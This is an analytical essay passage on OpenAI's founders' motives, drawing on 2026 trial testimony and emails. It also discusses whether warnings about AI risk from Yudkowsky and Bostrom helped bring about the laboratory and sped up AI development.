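The donors gave far less than the $1 billion announced. OpenAI's figures put the total at roughly $135 million. Musk testified that he had given roughly $38 million in donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That is less than 4% of the $1 billion, although he had promised to make up any shortfall from other donors.

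Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start and later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that". An early fundraising email from Brockman listed $10 million from Altman and $100,000 from Brockman himself. In his deposition, Brockman said he never gave the $100,000 and did not believe Altman gave the $10 million.

In November 2017, according to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that many of the people named on the website had contributed nothing. Bill Gates, whom Musk had worked hard to persuade, "didn't even stop by office".

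The billion-dollar figure was misleading, but it is weak evidence of greed, because the founders would have wanted to look credible beside Google whichever of the five motives they had. The shortfall mattered more later, when the founders decided they needed much more money than anyone had given.

### Why the founders wanted a company in 2017

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. Large computer clusters helped, he wrote, but "powerful ideas are produced by top people". If he was right, a non-profit with a few dozen excellent researchers could compete with Google.

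By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and he told Musk that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. These emails are in the timeline that OpenAI published in 2024.

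Ten billion dollars was ten times the sum in the announcement and more than seventy times what donors gave. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's estimate, Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed that in 2018 OpenAI become a for-profit company that did research and made hardware, and at some later date a government project. The last step suggests that getting rich was not Brockman's main aim.

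The order of events supports the founders' explanation that the cost of computers drove them towards a company. If they had secretly planned one from the start, you would expect signs of it before the cost estimates rose. The only clear sign from that period is Musk's suggestion in November 2015.

Once Sutskever and Brockman began negotiating over shares, though, money did affect their judgement. On 20 September 2017 they admitted to Musk and Altman that hopes of a payoff within two or three years had been driving their choices, and that they had not pushed harder about who would control AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. The admission is unusually credible because they volunteered it in private and it made them look bad.

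### Who would control the company

Altman testified that Musk initially asked for 90% of OpenAI's shares and later accepted less, though always a majority, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. By 4 September 2017, Musk seemed fairly firm about a stake of between 50% and 60%. He also wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI says he did not care about equity for its own sake but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

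On 13 September Musk described a seven-member board on which he could appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he expected the board to grow to about 16 people. His four seats would then give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum.

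Under his rules, however, a new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an appointment. Musk would have had four seats, and his appointees could therefore have slowed or prevented the loss of his control by blocking new directors.

Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract promising to give up control. Altman doubted that Musk would give it up voluntarily, because he had seen few founders of successful start-ups do so. He also recalled that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

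Someone who believes that whoever owns AGI may rule the world, and who trusts himself more than Page or Hassabis, has a strong reason to want control, so demanding it doesn't prove vanity. But someone who objects to anybody holding that much power should accept limits on his own power. Musk's reluctance to sign counts against him on this point, although the jury heard about it from an opponent.

Sutskever and Brockman made a similar argument in their email of 20 September. They told Musk, their largest donor, that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, but objected to any arrangement that would let Musk become a dictator. The founders had made the same argument against Google in 2015.

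They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, since his stated reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" In court Altman explained that he had been thinking of running for governor at the time, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). Yet in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman credited Altman with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the issue.

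Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

### Brockman's diary

Brockman kept private notes throughout these negotiations, and Musk's lawyers obtained them for the case. In September 2017, he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", according to a court order quoted by Fortune (2026). He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

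On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation like today's OpenAI. The founders were considering whether to accept Musk's terms for staying a non-profit. Brockman did not want to say they were committed to staying one, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

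In the same day's notes, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from" Musk by converting it without him, and that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied that Brockman was worrying about what would happen if he accepted Musk's terms, which he never did. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read in several ways, one of which supported Musk's claim of fraud, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026).

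The notes are strong evidence that in late 2017 Brockman cared about becoming very rich, preferred a company, and had scruples about how to get one. They are much weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2015, when he joined a non-profit in which he could not own shares. In his deposition he called becoming a billionaire a secondary motive that "definitely mattered". At the trial he testified that his finances still came second to OpenAI's mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

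### What the founders said under oath

Musk told the jury that he decided a non-profit was necessary after talking to Page, who did not seem alarmed enough about AI. "We don't want to have a Terminator outcome," he testified, according to Michigan Public (2026). He talked about AI so much at the time that his brother asked him to stop mentioning it at parties "because it's a buzzkill".

He also testified that he had come up with the idea, thought of the name and recruited the key people. "I could've started it as a for-profit and I specifically chose not to," he said, according to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The 2015 emails don't support all of this. The earliest surviving proposal for the laboratory is Altman's, and Musk suggested an ordinary company three weeks before the launch.

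Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of AGI. The draft he sent Musk in December 2015 is consistent with this, since it opposed concentrating AI in the hands of a few. Altman also said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead.

Musk and Altman each remembered the motive that best suited his case. Musk was suing over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, so it helped him if the non-profit form had been essential. OpenAI argued in its defence that Musk had wanted to run the company himself, so it helped Altman if the founders had always opposed control by one person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt went further and argued that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google.

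Sutskever's testimony did not entirely suit either side. He said nobody had promised that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, which helped Altman. He also said he had spent months collecting evidence of what he described as Altman's deception before he and other directors removed Altman in 2023. He had admired Musk as an entrepreneur, but told the court that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026).

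On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, but the verdict settled none of this. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, not the claims themselves (The Decoder, 2026).

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court would first have to consider whether he had sued in time. Even a new trial would be about whether the defendants had misused a charity, which jurors could decide without determining anyone's motives in 2015.

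### Why OpenAI's later success is weak evidence

Newsday (2026) reported that Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion by the time of the trial, although he had put none of his own money into OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he had not given most of it to the non-profit. Sutskever estimated his own stake at about $7 billion. The size of these stakes does not prove that the two men were after money from the start.

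A successful AI laboratory would probably have become a large business whatever its founders wanted. They needed billions of dollars for computers, and investors were more willing than donors to provide the money. A machine that can do a great deal of human work is also valuable to customers, even if the people who built it mainly feared it.

Suppose you start with a 20% chance that a founder joined mainly for money. Suppose also that a laboratory run by such people has a 10% chance of becoming an enormous business, compared with 8% for one run by people who mainly feared AI. After learning that OpenAI became an enormous business, you should raise your estimate to

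(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.08) ≈ 0.24

These numbers are invented, but the estimate hardly changes unless fearful founders were much less likely to build a big business. Perhaps they were somewhat less likely, since they could have stayed small or focused on safety research.

The founders also couldn't have counted on this success. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%". In 2015 someone who wanted to be rich could have taken Google's $6 million a year. OpenAI's revenue and the founders' stakes are better evidence of what they accepted after OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 than of what they wanted at the start.

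### The founders one by one

The table rates the evidence that each motive mattered to each founder in 2015. The ratings are judgements, and better documents could change them.

| Founder | Fear of an accident | Fear of a rival's power | Scientific ambition | Standing or control | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Altman | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
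| Brockman | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Sutskever | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |

Musk had warned about AI in public and paid for other people's safety research before Altman suggested a laboratory, and he still feared Google after leaving OpenAI's board. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, his only comment on the draft announcement was to ask that it state clearly that he had no financial interest in that company. OpenAI has said that it offered him equity several times and he declined. Declining would be hard to explain if his motive was money, though he did ask for most of the shares in 2017. The evidence that he wanted control is much stronger for 2017 than for 2015, when he agreed to be one of five people governing the technology and then one of three directors. He may have wanted control from the start, or only once success seemed possible.

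Brockman had wanted to work on AI since he left school, and his reading group at Stripe suggests that he took safety seriously before OpenAI existed. In January 2018 he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. The message was partly strategic, since he was trying to keep Musk's support and listed safety work as one way to keep the moral high ground. But Musk's emails at the time were about falling behind Google, and Brockman could have pleased him by promising only to catch up. Money clearly mattered to Brockman by September 2017, but there is no comparable evidence for 2015.

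**Sutskever** gave up the most pay. On a call in September 2017, he suggested that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and "friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for AI that is safe for people. This is the closest any founder came to stating Bostrom's concern as OpenAI's purpose, but he said it nearly two years after the launch. His earlier emails were mostly about ideas, talent and computers. He probably wanted to build AGI because it was the greatest problem in his field, and thought the danger was a reason to build it carefully.

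**Altman** is the hardest to judge. At the time of the trial, his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through YC, and he had given it some of his own money, so he probably did not start it to get rich. His essays are good evidence that he thought AI was dangerous. But he has also said that he already wanted to start an AGI effort in 2014. If he remembers correctly, he was attracted to building AGI before he had publicly given any reason to fear it. He put himself on every governing board he proposed in 2015, though he always shared the power with others.

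In 2017 the two people who worked most closely with him on OpenAI's future could not tell what he wanted, so they asked him. Seven weeks later, he told them that he cared most about the best result, and that they should "figure out the b-corp" if they weren't going to be happy with the non-profit.

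## Whether the warnings brought about the laboratory

In a Twitter post on 3 February 2023, Altman credited Yudkowsky in explaining OpenAI's origins and did not mention Google or money. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Later that month, Yudkowsky told the Bankless podcast that AI was likely to kill everyone.

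If Altman was right, Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for years, helped to start one of the companies racing to build it. That claim is about one decision in 2015. It doesn't follow that AI arrived sooner as a result or that Yudkowsky is to blame, although people often treat the three claims as one.

### How seriously to take the post

The post was at least partly a taunt. Yudkowsky thinks that faster progress towards AGI makes extinction more likely, so he was unlikely to welcome being told that he had sped it up more than anybody. The two men were not friends either, and in December 2022 Yudkowsky had written to Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. Smoking Robot took the February post as Altman firing back at a critic. The taunt is lost when people quote the line on its own. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, for example, presents it as a plain acknowledgement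 of Yudkowsky's influence.

The part of Altman's taunt about DeepMind is well supported, since Hassabis himself has described how he met Thiel. The part about OpenAI has only indirect support. The head of Yudkowsky's institute read drafts of Altman's 2015 essays, and the book Altman recommended in them drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas. But Altman did not name Yudkowsky in his emails to Musk that May and June, and Yudkowsky had no part in the planning. Altman was also recalling events from more than seven years earlier, and it suited him to share responsibility for the race with his best-known critic. He probably did get much of his interest in AGI from Yudkowsky, directly or through other people, but the records from 2015 do not support calling Yudkowsky's role "critical".

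Some of this influence may have had little to do with danger. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) points out that Yudkowsky began by advocating a faster route to the "singularity", the point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. He strongly influenced Thiel's early AI investments. Thiel complained to Altman that technology was stagnating, which pushed Altman towards ambitious engineering projects at YC, and the two men discussed DeepMind's progress. On this account, Yudkowsky helped persuade people that AGI was possible and important, and some of them did not need warnings of danger to take an interest in it.

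### The charge

The scientist Michael Nielsen has made a broader version of the accusation, aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described it to Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Berger said the movement had not grappled with this possibility, but he did not say that Nielsen was right, or even that the effect was clearly bad.

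This is a second-hand report of an opinion, so it is weak evidence that the charge is true. But it shows that a senior person on the accused side took the charge seriously. Berger's organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Yudkowsky judged the launch much more harshly. In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by damaging a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI. In his view, nothing else the people involved had done with their lives, including Musk's rockets and cars, mattered by comparison.

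The Puerto Rico conference did have something like that cooperative spirit. It is much less clear that the spirit would have lasted, since a few worried individuals would have had to keep cooperating while technology companies bid against each other for researchers.

Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, made the most careful version of the argument. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence.

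Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research did lead close to superintelligence, having a credible competitor close behind would deprive DeepMind of the comfortable lead that would have let it stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. Each side would trust itself more than the other, so each might release a system it was unsure of to pre-empt a rival it thought reckless. Hoffman also shared Scott Alexander's worry that published results would help less careful organisations. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence, OpenAI would be absorbing attention, talent and money that should have gone to the control problem. Hoffman's example was the Open Philanthropy grant that bought Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, which he called the organisation's largest ever. It exceeded Open Philanthropy's recent grants to Bostrom's institute, Yudkowsky's institute, FLI and a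 Berkeley research centre combined.

Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely. That view was common in 2017, and a reader who worked in machine learning commented that existing models already struggled with simple language tasks. That view now looks wrong, so the argument about racing is the important one. It depends on the assumption that, without OpenAI, DeepMind would have kept its lead and used it to be careful.

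Hoffman also reported that he had talked to many people in the AI risk community and found nobody willing to defend OpenAI "as conceived" as their own opinion. This counts against the crudest form of the charge, since most of the people issuing the warnings had not recommended a laboratory.

### What campaigners make of the story

In 2025 and 2026 the founding became a common example of good intentions going wrong. The podcast episode *Speedrun* describes Musk, Altman and Amodei as the people who warned most loudly and then raced to be the first to build what they had warned about, each believing that he alone could do it safely.

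People who want to halt or slow AI mostly use such stories to argue about strategy. For years the safety movement had preferred to work quietly, partly because it feared that publicity might start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* concedes that this fear "wasn't paranoid", because Bostrom's bestseller partly motivated OpenAI's founding. But it concludes that the quiet approach left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists and populist politicians are now filling. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by the campaigners da Rui and Fournes, argues for mass civic organisation as a neglected way to reduce the risk. Bostrom, by contrast, had recommended a network of well-informed donors.

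*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The 2017 grant to OpenAI is an early example of that closeness.

Torres's *TESCREAL* gives a more hostile account, which removes the irony. It traces the race to a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and includes transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists. (The title is an acronym for seven such groups.) If this is right, the warnings and the laboratories have a common cause in the belief that superhuman machines will decide humanity's future. That explanation fits Yudkowsky's early career well but fits Sutskever and Hinton badly, because they came to neural networks through ordinary academic research.

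### The replies

One reply is that AI was advancing anyway. The network that Sutskever helped build in 2012 had nothing to do with fear of extinction. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), his co-author Alex Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics processors in a bedroom at his parents' house. Google hired the network's makers because the method worked.

This is a good reply for Google's own research but a weaker one for DeepMind, which people worried about AI had helped to fund. R&D World lists Tallinn, who later paid for the Puerto Rico conference, among DeepMind's early investors, along with Thiel's firm and Musk. So part of what was happening "anyway" resulted from the same arguments.

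Others say that if somebody is going to build AGI, it is better for the builders to understand the risks. On this view, the world was lucky to get OpenAI and DeepMind rather than a hedge fund or a company that had never heard of the control problem. Events in 2026 give this some support. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. In September Altman and Amodei both called for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company that dismissed the risks would be unlikely to do this.

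But awareness did not make the laboratories able to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, which is roughly what Hoffman had predicted. Not everyone agrees that OpenAI stayed careful, either. When Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman (Hetzner, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*, 2024).

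A narrower defence is that OpenAI employed some of the first researchers to work on safety in modern neural networks. Hoffman granted this, and named Christiano and Amodei, who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others. The benefit is real but easy to overstate, since they could probably have done similar work at DeepMind or a university. Both had left by mid-2021. Amodei had also led OpenAI's work on language models, so the laboratory's concern for safety helped it attract someone who then made its systems much more capable.

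### Three histories without OpenAI's inspirations

The table gives estimates of what would have been missing without one of the influences. "Something like OpenAI" means an independent non-profit that aims to build AGI. The percentages are rough judgements that nobody can test.

| Absent | Founders missing | Money missing | Staff missing | Chance of something like OpenAI by the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
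| Bostrom's book | Probably none | Little | A few at most | 85% |
| The conference | Probably none | Little | A few at most | 90% |
| All risk arguments | Musk, and perhaps Altman | About half of donations | Most of the early safety researchers | 20% |

Musk would still have been afraid of AI without *Superintelligence*, because he already knew its arguments. Altman's case is less certain. He admired the book, but in 2023 he credited Yudkowsky instead. The ideas were also available elsewhere. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces them from I. J. Good to Vinge, who raised the possibility of the "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993. The book mostly added respectability. Without that, recruiting and fundraising would have been somewhat harder, though it is impossible to name a particular person who would have stayed away. The book could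 therefore have helped motivate Altman and still have been replaceable.

The conference was probably even less necessary, because neither Altman nor Brockman was there, although Yudkowsky claims that OpenAI came out of it. Without it, the only technical founder OpenAI might have missed is Sutskever, who was well known after 2012. The money most likely to have been lost was Musk's $10 million for other people's research. This is the firmest of the three estimates because the emails show the plan starting with Altman, but an unrecorded conversation in San Juan could overturn it.

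Without any of the risk arguments, far more would have changed. Musk would have lost his main reason to take part, and without him OpenAI would have lost about $38 million of the roughly $135 million it received in donations. It would also have lost Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. Together these make up about half the total, assuming that OpenAI's figure for other donors includes the grant. Amodei, Christiano and Olah would have had less reason to come to the dinner in Menlo Park, and the researchers who turned down higher salaries would have had one less reason to do so.

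Without the warnings, Brockman and Sutskever would almost certainly still have worked on AI. Altman might have too, given how excited he had been about the technology in 2014. A person could believe in AGI without dreading it. Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected human-level AI and was far more optimistic about controlling it than the people giving the warnings. It seems more likely than not that Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have started an ordinary company, without Musk's money and probably without the non-profit form.

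This estimate is the least certain, partly because DeepMind might not have existed in this scenario. If Yudkowsky had never introduced its founders to Thiel, and Tallinn had never invested, Google might have had no DeepMind to buy, and Musk might have had no reason to fear Hassabis.

The answer also depends on what counts as a risk argument. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". Someone who believed this could want a rival laboratory without worrying about an uncontrollable machine. Without the arguments about accidents, but with the fear of AGI having a single owner, the chance of something like OpenAI might have been closer to 50%. Musk's emails of early 2016 were mostly about the fear of a single owner.

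### How much sooner?

Even if the warnings were necessary for OpenAI, they may not have brought AGI much closer. Let p be the chance that, without them, no comparable laboratory would have taken OpenAI's place, and let d be the number of years by which that gap would have delayed AI. The expected acceleration is then

p × d

If p is 50% and d is two years, the warnings sped AI up by a year. If p is 25% and d is six months, they sped it up by about six weeks. Both pairs of numbers are defensible, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of eight, even before including the effect of DeepMind.

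The case for a large d rests on what OpenAI did much later. Its research on scaling laws (how models improve with more computing power and data) and its 2020 release of the language model GPT-3 showed competitors that bigger models kept getting better. Critics argue that this drew in investors and new rivals years before they would otherwise have come. The founders had no such plan in 2015, when Sutskever still thought the key ideas were missing. The warnings are therefore much less closely connected to the pace of AI than to the decision to found a laboratory.

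A year is short compared with the several decades of research on control that Bostrom had hoped for, but it might be very valuable to the employees who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow down. Any acceleration also has to be weighed against the research on control that the same warnings led people to fund, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

### Who is to blame?

Musk and Altman knew Bostrom's argument against adding competitors and still chose to start one. How harshly to judge them depends partly on whether they acted in good faith, and even their opponents are cautious about saying whether they did. Malo Bourgon, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he tries hard not to pretend to know what the companies' leaders are thinking. He added that many of them had written about superintelligence long before they were billionaires.

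The writers might still have foreseen what would happen. A warning that superintelligence could decide the future also tells ambitious people how powerful it would be. Suppose that 20 very rich people take the warning seriously, and that each has a 5% chance of responding by starting a laboratory. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even if nearly all of the 20 draw the intended lesson, there will probably still be a new laboratory. By 2014 Yudkowsky and Tallinn had seen DeepMind grow out of this sort of interest, so they had more reason than most to expect it to happen again. Silence would also have had a drawback, because Google would have gone on building AI while fewer people studied how to control it. Publishing the arguments was probably right despite the risk of prompting a new laboratory.

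Making introductions and giving money are harder to defend than writing, because they help a particular laboratory directly, as Yudkowsky and Tallinn helped DeepMind. Open Philanthropy paid for its seat at OpenAI in 2017, after Alexander and Bostrom had both explained in public how an open competitor could make things worse. According to Hoffman, it hoped Karnofsky would be a good influence there and did not think OpenAI was short of money. It was betting that a dangerous project would go ahead regardless and would be better with the right people inside it. Altman had made much the same bet when he wrote to Musk in May 2015.
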